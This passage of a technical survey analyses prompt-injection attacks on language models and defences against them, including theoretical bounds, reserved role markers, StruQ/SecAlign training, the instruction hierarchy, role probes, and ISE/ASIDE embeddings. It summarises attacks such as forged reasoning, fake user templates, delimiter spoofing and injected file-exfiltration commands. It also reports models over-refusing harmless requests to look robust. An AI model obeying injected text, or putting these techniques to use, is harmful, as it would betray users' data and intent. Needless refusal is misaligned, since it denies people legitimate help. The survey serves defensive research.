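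### Bounds that grow with the attacker's text

For their claim of impossibility Bhattarai and Vu cite an older result, which has something the other two proofs lack: an account of how attacker-written text moves the odds. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved:

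P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the weight of the bad component P₋ before anyone has written a prompt, and training may have made it tiny. A prompt x then updates the weights by Bayes' rule. The log odds of the bad component become

log [α / (1 − α)] + log [P₋(x) / P₊(x)]

so any text that the bad component finds more probable than the good one does pushes the whole model towards bad behaviour. Wolf and colleagues assume that the components are distinguishable: however much text has gone before, each new sentence typical of P₋ adds more than some fixed amount β to the log odds on average. They also assume that P₋ behaves badly after every possible prompt. It follows that a prompt of

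(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences exists that brings the model's expected behaviour to within ε of the bad component's level.

The formula quantifies the idea of a soft preference. From experiments with Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate that log 1/α is between 18 and 30 and β is between 5 and 20. With ε = 0.1, the guaranteed length is between two and seven sentences. Even if the bad component starts with a weight of one in ten trillion (log 1/α of about 30), an attacker who gains 5 per sentence can overcome this within a paragraph. The result also covers greedy decoding, because the whole distribution converges on the bad component, which makes it much stronger than a claim that bad output has non-zero probability.

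Common defences lengthen the prompt an attacker needs but do not make the attack impossible. If the operator generates n responses and keeps the best-behaved one, the attacker needs (log n)/β more sentences, which is fewer than two for 1,000 responses at the lowest estimate of β. If a system prompt encourages good behaviour, the attacker must add a number of sentences roughly proportional to its length. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies also increase the number of sentences the attacker needs.

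Wolf and colleagues tested the mechanism on Llama 2 13B chat. They could not extract a bad component from the model, so they fine-tuned a copy on statements with an undesirable trait, such as low agreeableness, and used the copy to generate prompts. Longer prompts made the original model behave worse, and the fitted values implied a turning point at about three sentences, close to what they observed. An encouraging system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. In the untuned base model, β was about a fifth as large as in the chat model. They conjecture that training against a behaviour may make it both rarer and easier to single out with a prompt.

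The assistant whose s(x) can rise by at most 4 is a model in which hostile text can add only a limited amount of evidence. The first hostile sentence might add 2, the next 1, and the rest ever smaller amounts. The assumption about β excludes this case by definition, so the argument that trained precedence can always be overcome depends on whether that assumption fits models with trained precedence.

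The theory may not apply to an email with an injected command, because it treats a hostile sentence in the prompt as evidence about which kind of text the model is producing. That makes sense when a user writes in the voice of a malicious character and the model continues in the same voice. In a chat template, though, the email and the reply have different authors. A well-behaved assistant and a badly behaved one can both receive the same email, and only their replies differ. If the model's good and bad components assign the email the same probability, the ratio P₋(x)/P₊(x) is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the email doesn't shift the model toward either component. Developers who pair injected emails with good replies in training are trying to produce this situation. For their results on system prompts and conversations, Wolf and colleagues instead assume that the good component always assigns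 a badly behaved sentence a lower probability than the bad component does.

Experiments are needed to determine how close a trained model comes to ignoring the content of the email in this way. The paper's experiments concern personality traits and opinions, and include no conflict between sources of different rank. The paper predates the instruction hierarchy by a year.

### Whether a winning text exists

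Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) take a different approach, which doesn't use the mixture. In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, they prove that for every possible set of output vectors, a transformer of the usual kind has some set of input vectors that produces it.

The core of the proof is short. A layer of such a model takes a vector x, normalises it, applies some function f, and adds the result back to x. Normalisation keeps its output within a fixed range, so the term f(norm(x)) can't exceed some size M, while x itself can be as large as one likes. To reach a target y, one needs an x that satisfies

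x = y − f(norm(x))

The right-hand side maps a large enough ball into itself, and by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map of this kind maps at least one point to itself. That point is the required input. Stacking layers preserves this property, and training can't remove it because the argument works for any continuous f. Jiang and Haghtalab demonstrated this by making GPT-2 output a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article, written years after the model was trained.

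The theorem doesn't prove premise 4, because it assumes an attacker with much more control over the input than a real one has. The theorem is about input vectors, but an attacker can supply only tokens, each with one fixed vector from the embedding matrix, and the required x may not match any of them. Jiang and Haghtalab state that for this reason their results don't directly apply to attacks through prompts. The theorem also lets the attacker choose the input at every position, while the supplier writes only the email. Finally, the theorem shows only that a suitable input exists, and finding it may be computationally hard. Jiang and Haghtalab add that this hardness offers little protection, since an attacker needs to succeed only on some targets and may have a lot of computing power.

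Experiments with actual tokens address the question more directly. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) took short passages from Wikipedia and used GCG and a related search method to find up to ten tokens to place before each passage. The goal was to make a chosen word the model's top prediction, so that the model would output it under greedy decoding. On Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, they could produce the passage's true next word in over 97% of cases, and any of the model's 75 most likely next words at least 85% of the time.

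The most relevant result for trained precedence used targets drawn uniformly from the whole vocabulary, nearly all of which were very improbable under the model. On Falcon-7b, the search reached 46% of them. Among those it reached, improbable words needed about as many tokens as probable ones, and some of the least likely words became the model's top prediction after four tokens or fewer. A large initial margin therefore did not predict how hard a target would be to reach. A developer who measures s(x) = −20 on ordinary injections learns little about the worst case.

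However, the search failed to reach more than half of these targets. Some may have been unreachable with ten tokens, while for others the search may have missed a prompt that works, and the results don't show which. The models tested also had no training in instruction precedence, and the targets were single words. A tool call that forwards files is longer and therefore harder to force, but an email also has room for far more than ten tokens.

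Bhargava and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how much an attacker's tokens can change the output of a single attention layer. If the rest of the input pulls that output too far from the attacker's target, no set of k tokens can correct it. The attacker's maximum influence is proportional to k and depends on the size of the layer's weight matrices. An attacker can therefore raise the limit by adding tokens, and the proof covers only one layer, while a real model has dozens.

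### Results that point the other way

One way to try to build the model in which no email moves s(x) by more than 4 is to impose a Lipschitz bound, which is a number K such that the output never changes by more than K times the change in the input. A small enough K would cap the effect of any email, but it would have to be very small because the supplier can replace the entire text.

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained transformers that keep to such a bound in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*. Their 145-million-parameter model with K below 10 correctly predicted 21% of next tokens in internet text, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to let the bound grow to 10²⁶⁴, which is too large to provide a useful guarantee.

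That figure is an upper bound that combines the worst case of every component. The model's real sensitivity is probably far lower. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest internal value was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. A competent model could therefore have a small maximum shift that this method cannot prove. The trade-off is much less severe on small image classifiers, where Newhouse and colleagues cut the bound from about 7,600 to 15 with no loss of accuracy, and the resulting network was more robust to attack.

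Other researchers leave the model unchanged and obtain a guarantee from the procedure around it. SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks, makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, runs the model on all of them and takes the majority result. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the formal guarantee. If a single altered copy defeats the attack with probability 0.8, for example, a majority of 11 copies does so about 99% of the time. The proof assumes that the attacker's suffix stops working once at least k of its characters change. This suits GCG suffixes, which tend to be fragile, but an injection in fluent English can survive a few typing errors. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces the strict assumption with a probabilistic one, under which a suffix may still work with some small probability after k changes. The guarantee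 still depends on how the attack behaves, and an adaptive attacker can choose one that behaves differently.

Some recent certificates cover related problems. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) offers guarantees that extend to an agent's tool calls, but they apply to attackers who tamper with the training data. *PRA-RAG* (2026) limits how far false passages in retrieved documents can shift the meaning of an answer, and treats prompt injection as a separate problem.

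RobustRAG, from *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024), comes closest to a guarantee against hostile text in the input. When an application retrieves several passages to answer a question, RobustRAG runs the model on each passage separately, then combines the answers by a rule designed to keep a limited number of corrupted passages from determining the result. On a set of questions about current events, it answered 71% correctly without an attack, and for 38% it could certify a correct answer whatever the corrupted passages contained. An ordinary system answered 69% correctly and could certify none. In tests with attacks, including indirect prompt injection, the attacks' success rates fell from over 90% to about 10%.

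RobustRAG uses standard models with a shared token stream, and the passage each model receives may fully hijack it. The guarantee comes from keeping the passages in separate runs, which enforces separation between sources. It also requires most of the sources to be honest, so it doesn't cover an assistant summarising the supplier's email, where the only source is written entirely by the supplier.

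## Role tokens and how models represent them

Developers can mark where each source begins without changing the model's architecture. They reserve a few tokens for this purpose and prevent outsiders from writing them.

### Reserved markers and the filter

In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) built a system of this kind for applications that send a model one prompt and one piece of data. A conventional program, which they call the front end, takes the prompt and the data as separate arguments, as Willison had wanted in 2022, and joins them with delimiters made from five reserved tokens. These tokens replace the hash marks, the colon and the words "instruction", "input" and "response" in an older format whose delimiters anyone could type.

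The front end first deletes from the data any string that would turn into a reserved token. It repeats this until nothing changes, because deleting a marker from the middle of another can leave a complete one behind. Harmony instead splits imitation markers into ordinary tokens. Either method keeps the reserved markers out of the data, but the words between markers still come from a vocabulary that instructions and data share.

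A new token also needs an embedding. Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning alone couldn't teach the model a useful vector from scratch, so they started each reserved token with the vector of the text it replaces. The token that marks the data starts with the vector for "input", and training then moves the two apart. Because the vectors are the same at the start of training, the model can't yet distinguish an unforgeable marker from a word that anyone can type. This may be why a pair of hash marks in the data still worked to some extent as a fake marker. Chen and colleagues therefore deleted hash marks from the data as well.

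The StruQ paper also tests its defence against nine near copies of its delimiters, which vary the spacing, capitals and number of hash marks, or use typos and words with similar embeddings. With one attempt on each of 208 test inputs, the most effective of these attacks succeeded on 96% of inputs for models without the defence and 1% for the StruQ models.

Markers protect an application only if the application puts the right text under each one. *When Context Gets Root* (2026), on privilege escalation in the software around language models, treats correct labelling as a security requirement, because models learn to give text under a privileged tag more influence. If the office assistant's software copied the supplier's email into a system message, the model's training would lead it to give the email more influence.

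### Training precedence on top of the markers

A marker affects what a model does only after training. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of examples in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, the paper that gave the hierarchy its name. The first kind teaches the model to follow lower-ranked instructions that fit the higher-ranked ones. Using a method they call context synthesis, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces, placed the pieces at different ranks, and trained the model to respond as it would to the whole request.

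The second kind, context ignorance, covers instructions that don't fit with higher-ranked ones. The model is trained to respond as if it had never received the lower-ranked instruction. For web search, Wallace and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train another model to write injections into search results, then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to give the same answers it gave without them. They treated every instruction in a tool's output as one to ignore, which is a simpler rule than the one in OpenAI's later *Model Spec*.

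To test whether the model had learned more than a list of attacks, Wallace and colleagues trained it without examples of jailbreaks, password extraction or injections through tools other than the browser. Robustness to these attacks still rose by up to 34%. Training also worked much better than a system message that explained which instructions take precedence. However, the model became more likely to refuse harmless requests that resembled attacks. The tests used a fixed set of attacks, and the researchers expected their models to remain vulnerable to powerful adversaries.

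StruQ's training is simpler. Chen and colleagues leave half of the examples clean. In a quarter, they add an instruction from another example to the end of the data. In the rest, they add a fake answer between fake delimiters and then a new instruction, much like the finished summary that Willison used in 2023. Examples without data stay clean. In every case, the model is trained only to make the response to the genuine prompt more probable. On two models with about 7 billion parameters, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, this cut the success rate of every hand-written attack to 2% or less, with almost no loss in the quality of ordinary answers. GCG, with white-box access and 500 steps per input, still succeeded on more than half of the inputs.

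Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, attribute this weakness to the loss. A classifier with two classes can't make one more likely without making the other less likely. A language model has an enormous number of possible responses, so raising the probability of a good summary may take little away from the response that obeys the injection. SecAlign therefore trains on triples: an input x with an injection, the wanted response w, and the unwanted response l. The triples need no human labelling. The injected instruction comes from another example in the dataset, and that example's correct answer serves as l. The method then applies direct preference optimisation, a standard way to train a model on pairs of better and worse responses, with the loss

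−log σ( β log [p(w | x) / p₀(w | x)] − β log [p(l | x) / p₀(l | x)] )

Here p is the model in training, p₀ is a frozen copy from before training, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and β is a constant, set to 0.1. The loss falls as w becomes more probable, and l less probable, relative to the frozen copy. If w and l were the only possible responses, the difference inside σ would be β times the amount by which training has lowered s(x), the log odds of following the injection. SecAlign therefore trains the margin directly, at least on the inputs in its dataset.

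On Llama-7B, the average log probability of the unwanted response was about −140 after StruQ's training and about −300 after SecAlign's. These figures sum over all the tokens in a response, so they don't show the margin at the first token, where responses that obey and ignore the injection may already differ. In their own white-box tests on two instruction-tuned models, Chen and colleagues limited the strongest optimised attack to success rates of 1% and 8%.

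OpenAI's direct successor to the 2024 method uses reinforcement learning. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the hierarchy as a rule about sets. Let B₀ be all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that satisfy the instructions of the i-th role, counting from the highest. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any response is in both, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

So the model obeys a lower-ranked instruction whenever some response can satisfy both it and every higher-ranked instruction. Taken literally, this rule would have the assistant follow the supplier's injected instruction, because it can both summarise the email and forward the files. The two instructions conflict only if a higher role has restricted where files may go. Wallace and colleagues' blanket rule for tool outputs didn't have this gap.

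In training, a second model writes a conflicting low-ranked message, tries it on the current version of the model, gets a pass or fail result, and revises the message within a fixed budget. The tasks are easy apart from the conflict, and a short program grades each response, for example by checking whether it reveals a PIN. GPT-5-Mini's average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Human testers, who could refine their attacks over dozens of attempts, broke 11.7% of tasks, down from 36.2%. However, an attacker model that Guo and colleagues trained against the finished system made steady progress.

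They also found that a model can appear robust by refusing too much. Leaving out the tasks that penalise needless refusals raised robustness to 95.7% but lowered the score for handling harmless requests from 95.0% to 83.1%.

Two other methods change the training pairs or the loss. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) takes two conflicting text-processing instructions and runs a program for each to produce the preferred and rejected responses. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains models on five instruction ranks and penalizes more severe violations more heavily.

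A model can score well on examples like these without using the markers. Edelman and colleagues distinguish structure-based mechanisms, which rely on the markers around a message, from content-based ones, which rely on its style and meaning. For example, a short request is probably from a user, and a block of structured data is probably from a tool. Both mechanisms give the same answer in ordinary conversations, so training on them does little to favor reliance on the markers. The two give different answers on contaminated examples, but training on those can introduce another shortcut. In StruQ and SecAlign, the genuine instruction always comes before the data, so a model that followed the first instruction would also fit the training set. Ye and colleagues cite earlier work by Wang and colleagues in which fine-tuning on roles produced shortcuts based on position.

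### Probes trained on the tags alone

When a model obeys an injected command, its hidden states may represent the command as the user's, or they may correctly represent it as tool output and the model obeys it anyway. The model's output doesn't show which happened, so Ye and colleagues designed their role probes to find out.

In real conversations, user text has user tags and also sounds like a user, so a classifier trained on conversations could learn the style and ignore the tags. Ye and colleagues avoided this by taking 250 passages of web text, none of them written as instructions, and placing each one under five different tags: system, user, assistant, tool, and the tag for the reasoning a model writes before its answer. This gave 1,250 sequences for each model. They added random filler so that position wouldn't reveal the tag, and used only the hidden states of the passage's own tokens.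 At each layer, the probe computes

P(r | h) = exp(w_r·h + b_r) / Σₖ exp(wₖ·h + bₖ)

where h is a token's hidden state, r is one of the roles, the sum runs over all the roles, and training fits the vectors w and the constants b. Ye and colleagues call the probability for the user role "Userness", and name the others in the same way.

They accepted a probe only if it identified the tags accurately on passages it hadn't been trained on and also worked on real conversations with correct tags. The first condition is relevant to the inseparability theorem of Pant and colleagues, which assumed that trusted and untrusted text overlap in the hidden states. Here a linear classifier could tell apart versions of the same text that differed only in their tags, so the tag does affect the hidden states of the words it encloses.

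Compared with style, role tags have a weak effect on how the model represents roles. In a conversation about growing tomatoes, the probe for gpt-oss-20b gave the model's reasoning text an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The average was 83% after Ye and colleagues removed every tag, and 85% when they put the whole conversation inside user tags. In that last case, the probe gave the same text only a 2% probability of being user text.

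They then took 200 real conversations and measured how the probes classified the users' messages, first under the correct user tags and then under tool tags. The second condition resembles an indirect injection, in which text that sounds like a user arrives from a tool. If the tags settled the matter, Userness would fall to about zero. These are the averages at the middle layers:

| Model | Userness, user tags | Toolness, user tags | Userness, tool tags | Toolness, tool tags |
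|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 0.0% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 3.8% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 5.3% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 4.1% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Tags affected assistant-style text even less, and its Assistantness was 85–98% under tool tags. The pattern held from the early layers to the last, and Ye and colleagues conclude that tags "act only as weak offsets" to style.

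The table also gives a rough measure of how weak the tag's effect is. In a probe of this form, the log odds of "user" against "tool" are a linear function of the hidden state, so if tag and style each add their own vector, their effects on the log odds add up too. Calculated from the averages, the log odds under user tags are about 3 for each of the last three models. Switching to tool tags lowers them by 1.0 for gpt-oss-120b, 1.4 for Nemotron and 1.7 for Qwen, which is between a third and a little over half of the drop needed to reach even odds. In gpt-oss-20b the tag lowers the log odds by more than 5, but they start above 7 and stay positive, so style still outweighs the tag. That model also obeyed fake user commands most often in the tests on a web-browsing agent, so a strong effect of the tag on the probe doesn't by itself make a model safe.

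### From probe readings to successful attacks

Ye and colleagues next asked whether this confusion predicts which attacks work. They first tested forged reasoning, in which the attacker adds a passage that imitates the target model's reasoning and concludes that the request is allowed. The attack succeeded about 60% of the time on a benchmark of 313 harmful requests, across six models that nearly always refused the same requests without the forged passage. The attacker sent one message per request and had no access to the models' weights. Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones.

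The forgeries' success depended on their style. When another model rewrote them in plainer prose with the same argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, the probe's estimated probability that a text was reasoning was 79% for the original forgeries, 68% for the model's real reasoning, and 29% for the rewritten forgeries. Across 626 attempts of both kinds, the success rate was 9% in the group with the lowest probe readings and 90% in the group with the highest.

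In a second experiment, Ye and colleagues tested standard indirect injection. They wrote 212 templates to wrap around one fixed command to upload a file of secrets. Some templates stated in plain words that the text came from the user or from a tool, others imitated the chat formats of other models, and some had nothing to do with roles. For each of 1,000 attempts, they randomly chose a template and one of ten Wikipedia pages, hid the wrapped command in the page, and asked an agent running gpt-oss-20b to summarise the page. They never revised a template after a failure. Before the model generated anything, they measured the average Userness of the command's tokens, excluding the template.

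The success rate rose almost steadily with Userness, from 2% in the lowest group to 70% in the highest. Templates that claimed to be from the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness. Such templates might be better attacks regardless of Userness, so Ye and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that controlled for the role each template claimed. Userness still predicted success, with a coefficient of 6.0 and a standard error of 1.3. If two templates claim the same role and one scores 10 percentage points higher in Userness, its odds of success are about 1.8 times as high.

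The system role depends on position in a similar way. When the tags were removed and the turns were shuffled, gpt-oss-20b's earliest tokens scored close to 100% for Systemness, and the score fell as the conversation went on. A real system prompt inserted at token 100 scored about 5%.

### What the probes leave open

The study covers four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, but the experiments that link probe readings to attack success used only gpt-oss-20b. The probes are also linear, so they can find a role only if the model represents it as a direction in the hidden states. Ye and colleagues acknowledge both limits. On the second, they point out that tags, style and plain statements of role all move the readings in the same direction, and that the readings predict behaviour.

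A less direct problem is that the probes examine the words of a message, while the model could keep a reliable record of the source elsewhere, for instance at the marker itself, and retrieve it through attention when it decides what to do. The attack results are consistent with this. In gpt-oss-120b, user-style text under tool tags scored 85% for Userness, yet the model obeyed at most 2 of 100 fake user commands hidden in web pages. Ye and colleagues attribute such refusals to memorised attack patterns, since requests to upload secrets are a familiar attack. That is plausible, but a model that recovers the true source late in its computation would also refuse. Injecting harmless, unfamiliar requests would help separate the two explanations, because the model would have no memorised pattern to match.

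The experiments also changed the text and observed the effect on both the probe and the model's behaviour, so userness could be a sign of whatever makes an attack work rather than the cause. A more direct test would keep the text fixed and shift the hidden states along the probe's user direction.

In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026), who work at the security vendor Operant AI, independently tested a version of the role probe. They compared it with four other ways of detecting injections from a model's internal state, using 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless inputs on each of two newer models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. They report the area under the curve, the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless input, so 0.5 is guessing. On Qwen, the probe scored 0.82 for successful attacks and 0.63 for failed ones, compared with 0.80 and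 0.76 on Gemma. The association between probe scores and attack success therefore extends to other models, though only slightly on Gemma.

A measure of how far attention shifts away from the trusted instruction did better on successful attacks, with 0.95 on Qwen and 0.89 on Gemma. This suggests that how the injection reaches the answer matters at least as much as the role its words appear to have. Gupta and Tembey did not strictly replicate the work of Ye and colleagues, because they measured Systemness where Ye and colleagues had used Userness for agent injections, and Systemness depends heavily on position in gpt-oss-20b.

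They also cite a result by Dong and colleagues that is hard to explain by misperception of roles alone. Dong and colleagues examined 634 turns in which an agent running the small model Qwen3-8B encountered an injection and a probe detected it. In 47% of those turns, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action.

### A reliable cue among forgeable ones

The probe results support premise 2, that the model has to infer authority from learned cues, but they change the explanation of how that inference fails. Ye and colleagues write that "the boundary does not exist in latent space", which is stronger than their evidence, since they could train the probes only because the tags alter the hidden states. The reserved marker is present in the stream, outsiders can't forge it, and it shifts the representation in the right direction. But style, position and plain claims about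 the source shift the representation along the same direction, often further, and whoever writes the message controls its style and claims.

*The Self-Correction Illusion* found a similar imbalance in behaviour by measuring how often a model pointed out an error in a passage under different labels. Wrapping the passage in a system-role message with a meaningless tag raised the rate by 13 points to 30%, no more than a plain boundary without any role did. Changing the tag to "memory", an ordinary word that anyone can write, raised the rate to 70%, a much larger effect than that of the role token.

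Models learn how much weight to give each cue, so further training could in principle make them rely more on the marker. It is unknown whether StruQ or SecAlign does this or mostly teaches a shortcut, such as following the first instruction, because none of the four models that Ye and colleagues probed had been trained with either method. A developer can also strengthen the cue itself. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues suggested specialised embeddings for messages at different ranks, which would encode the source in each token's vector instead of relying on attention to carry it there from the marker.

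## Segment embeddings and rotated embeddings

Besides putting markers between messages, the application can give the model a separate list of role labels, one per token. Every token in the supplier's email would get the label "data". Two designs use these labels to alter the embeddings, so identical tokens with different roles no longer share a representation at the input.

### Measuring separation without an attacker

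To compare such designs, researchers need a measure of how well a model keeps instructions and data apart. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, proposed one that needs no malicious text. They treat a model as a function g with two inputs, an instruction s and some data d, and leave open what happens to them inside. They then add an unrelated test instruction x, first to the data and then to the instruction, and compare the outputs:

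separation = average of D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) )

D is any measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If a model joins its two inputs, x ends up in the same place whether it came from the instructions or the data, so the separation is zero. If the model follows x in the instructions but treats it as text in the data, the two distributions differ greatly.

Nobody can compute this directly, because there are too many possible outputs and some companies don't reveal their models' probabilities. The practical version uses test instructions with a one-word answer that would rarely appear by chance. In one example, the task is to classify the sentiment of a paragraph about a product launch, and the test instruction asks what a group of crows is called. If "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the question. Utility is the share of examples in which the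 model executes the test instruction when it is placed among the instructions. The SEP score is the share of those executed examples in which the model does not execute the test instruction when it is placed in the data. A model that executes 80 of 100 test instructions when they are among the instructions, and 60 of those 80 when they are in the data, has a utility of 80% and a SEP score of 25%.

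The dataset, also called SEP (for "Should it be Executed or Processed?"), has 9,160 examples. GPT-4 generated the tasks and the data from 30 hand-written task types. The researchers wrote 100 test instructions with their answers and placed each instruction at random at the start or end of the text, so that its position wouldn't decide the result.

Nine models scored between 13.3% (Phi-3-mini) and 73.2% (Gemma-2B), with the system prompt as the instruction and the user message as the data. GPT-4 scored 20.8%, well below GPT-3.5 at 56.6%. Zverev and colleagues suspect that more capable models are better at doing two tasks at once, so they do both. Gemma-2B's high score covers few examples, because it executed only 37% of the test instructions even when they were in the system prompt. The setup puts all nine models at a disadvantage, because developers train them to obey user messages, which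 were the data here.

When a prompt specified which text was data, GPT-4's score rose to 95.3%, though GPT-4 had helped write the dataset. The same approach raised the seven open models' average score only from 37.5% to 52.6%. Fine-tuning raised that average to 95.5%, but average utility fell from 67.8% to 50.0%, and Llama 2 7B's utility fell from 83.3% to 16.5%. Zverev and colleagues concluded that a real solution would probably need new approaches, perhaps in the architecture.

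Later training results make that conclusion look less secure, because they show that a high SEP score doesn't require a new architecture. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025) applied StruQ's training, which includes examples of injections, to a model with the standard architecture. Attack success on SEP fell from 79.1% to 2.0%, and the quality of ordinary answers held steady. Penman (2026), in *Semantic Overlays*, also fine-tuned a standard 9-billion-parameter model to a SEP score of about 98%, but utility dropped from 92.5% to between 64% and 80%.

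Penman also found a fault in the published grader, which counts a short answer even when it appears inside an unrelated word. Correcting it raised the score of Penman's own defence from 97.2% to 98.8%, so the error is small, at least near the top of the scale. A bigger limit is that the test instructions, such as a question about crows, aren't attacks. Some later studies turn them into attacks. *SecOPD* (2026), for instance, runs each SEP example under six fixed variants, some with a fake completed answer or a command to ignore earlier instructions.

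### A learned vector for each role

Instructional Segment Embedding (ISE) is the older of the two designs. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, took the idea from BERT, an earlier language model that added one vector to every word of a first sentence and another to every word of a second. ISE does the same with roles. There are four: system, user, data and output. For a token with index x and role h, the model's input is

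token vector E[x] + role vector S[h]

Suppose the embedding of "Forward" were (3, 1, 0, 2) and the role vector for data were (0.5, −0.2, 0.1, 0). In the supplier's email, the word would enter the model as (3.5, 0.8, 0.1, 2). Every other word of the email would shift by the same amount. The model learns the four role vectors during fine-tuning, together with all its other weights. With embeddings of 4,096 numbers, the role vectors add only 16,384 parameters.

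Wu and colleagues give two reasons for preferring ISE to role tokens. Role tokens mark the source at only a few positions, and the signal may fade over a long text such as a novel. Attackers may also learn an application's delimiters and copy them. ISE avoids the second problem because the application assigns the label. Pant and colleagues count soft segment markers as forgeable, but ISE gives every word of an email the data vector, whatever the word is.

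In the first experiments, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on about 52,000 ordinary instruction examples, with system and user text sharing one role. They then ran four fixed attacks from the StruQ paper, with one attempt on each of 208 inputs. A model with reserved delimiters followed the injection 49.4% of the time on average, and adding ISE cut this to 33.7%. In a harder version, where the injection appears both before and after the genuine data, ISE cut the rate from 49.3% to 38.9%. When the training data also contained injections, ISE had much less room to reduce the rate. Delimiters alone kept it below 1% on the first set of attacks, and ISE lowered it from 17.1% to 9.7% on the harder set.

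A second group of experiments used Llama 3 8B and conversations modelled on those of Wallace and colleagues, with GPT-4o splitting 10,000 prompts into system, user and data parts. ISE raised robustness to direct and indirect injections by 5 to 25 points, depending on the training set and the attack. It also made the model less likely to reveal its system prompt. Scores for following instructions rose by up to 4.1 points, so the model didn't become more robust by being less helpful. All of these attacks were static, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that ISE offers limited robustness against adaptive ones.

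The paper's appendices include a test of 17 attacks on models trained only on ordinary examples. The average attack success rate was 75% with plain-text delimiters, and it stayed at 75% with either ISE or reserved delimiters alone. With both together, it fell to 49%. It is odd that ISE had no effect alone if the role vector is supposed to supply information that the model lacks. Perhaps the reserved tokens help the model learn what the role vectors stand for, but Wu and colleagues don't test this and only recommend using the two together.

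For the other result, they gave the data the user's role vector at test time, so the role vectors no longer distinguished the request from the injected text. Under the simplest attack, the model trained on ordinary conversations had resisted 64% of injections without ISE and 82% with it. With the wrong vector on the data, it still resisted 76%, so it kept about two thirds of the benefit without the information meant to produce it. With 208 inputs, each figure could be off by about 5 points, but the pattern was similar for a second training set. Some of ISE's benefit may come from how training with role vectors changes the rest of the model.

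### A quarter turn for data

ASIDE, short for Architecturally Separated Instruction-Data Embeddings, has only two roles and nothing new to learn. Instruction tokens keep their usual embeddings. For data tokens, the model first splits the embedding into pairs of numbers and turns each pair by 90 degrees:

(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, …) becomes (−x₂, x₁, −x₄, x₃, …)

If "Forward" has the embedding (3, 1, 0, 2) in the user's request, it has (−1, 3, −2, 0) in the supplier's email. The two are orthogonal, since their dot product is 3·(−1) + 1·3 + 0·(−2) + 2·0 = 0. This holds for every word, because each pair of coordinates contributes −x₁x₂ + x₂x₁ = 0. The rotation also preserves the length, which is √14 in both cases.

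A rotation also preserves the distances between data words. If "invoice" and "bill" have similar vectors, their rotated versions are just as similar to each other. The model therefore keeps what it learned in pretraining about relations between words, in a different orientation. Zverev and colleagues could instead have given data tokens a separate embedding matrix. That would double the number of embedding parameters, and training them properly would take a huge amount of text with a role label on every token, which isn't available on the web.

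Developers can add the rotation to a pretrained model, but they then have to fine-tune it because the model has never processed rotated embeddings. The change takes a few lines of code that rotate the embedding of each token whose role label is "data". The chat template's special tokens keep their instruction embeddings. To check the choice of angle, Zverev and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3 8B with eight angles from 22.5 to 180 degrees. The SEP score rose steadily up to 90 degrees, where it reached 71.4%, and then fell.

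### Three designs with the same training

The main comparison used six pretrained models: Llama 2 at 7 and 13 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B. Standard, ISE and ASIDE versions of each model went through the same fine-tuning, which included no attacks.

ASIDE raised the SEP score over the standard version in all six models, by 12.3 points (Llama 2 7B) to 44.1 points (Mistral). ISE made no consistent difference. On Qwen3 8B, for example, the standard version scored 45.3%, ISE 34.7% and ASIDE 71.4%.

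Utility on SEP stayed within about two points for three of the models and rose by seven for Qwen3. It fell by seven for Llama 3.1 and from 45.0% to 25.3% for Mistral. The largest gain in separation was therefore measured on only the quarter of examples in which Mistral still executed the test instruction. Zverev and colleagues attribute Mistral's drop to a brittle measure and point out that the model's score on AlpacaEval, a general test of answer quality, rose slightly. But on AlpacaEval, ISE scored highest on all six models and ASIDE scored lowest on four.

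They then ran fixed injections. BIPIA hides instructions in emails, web pages, tables and code that a model has to work with. StruQ-OOD is the harder set from the ISE paper, with the injection before and after the data. These are the attack success rates, in percent:

| Model | BIPIA-text: standard | ISE | ASIDE | StruQ-OOD: standard | ISE | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 19.0 | 19.1 | 4.8 | 45.3 | 47.7 | 50.2 |
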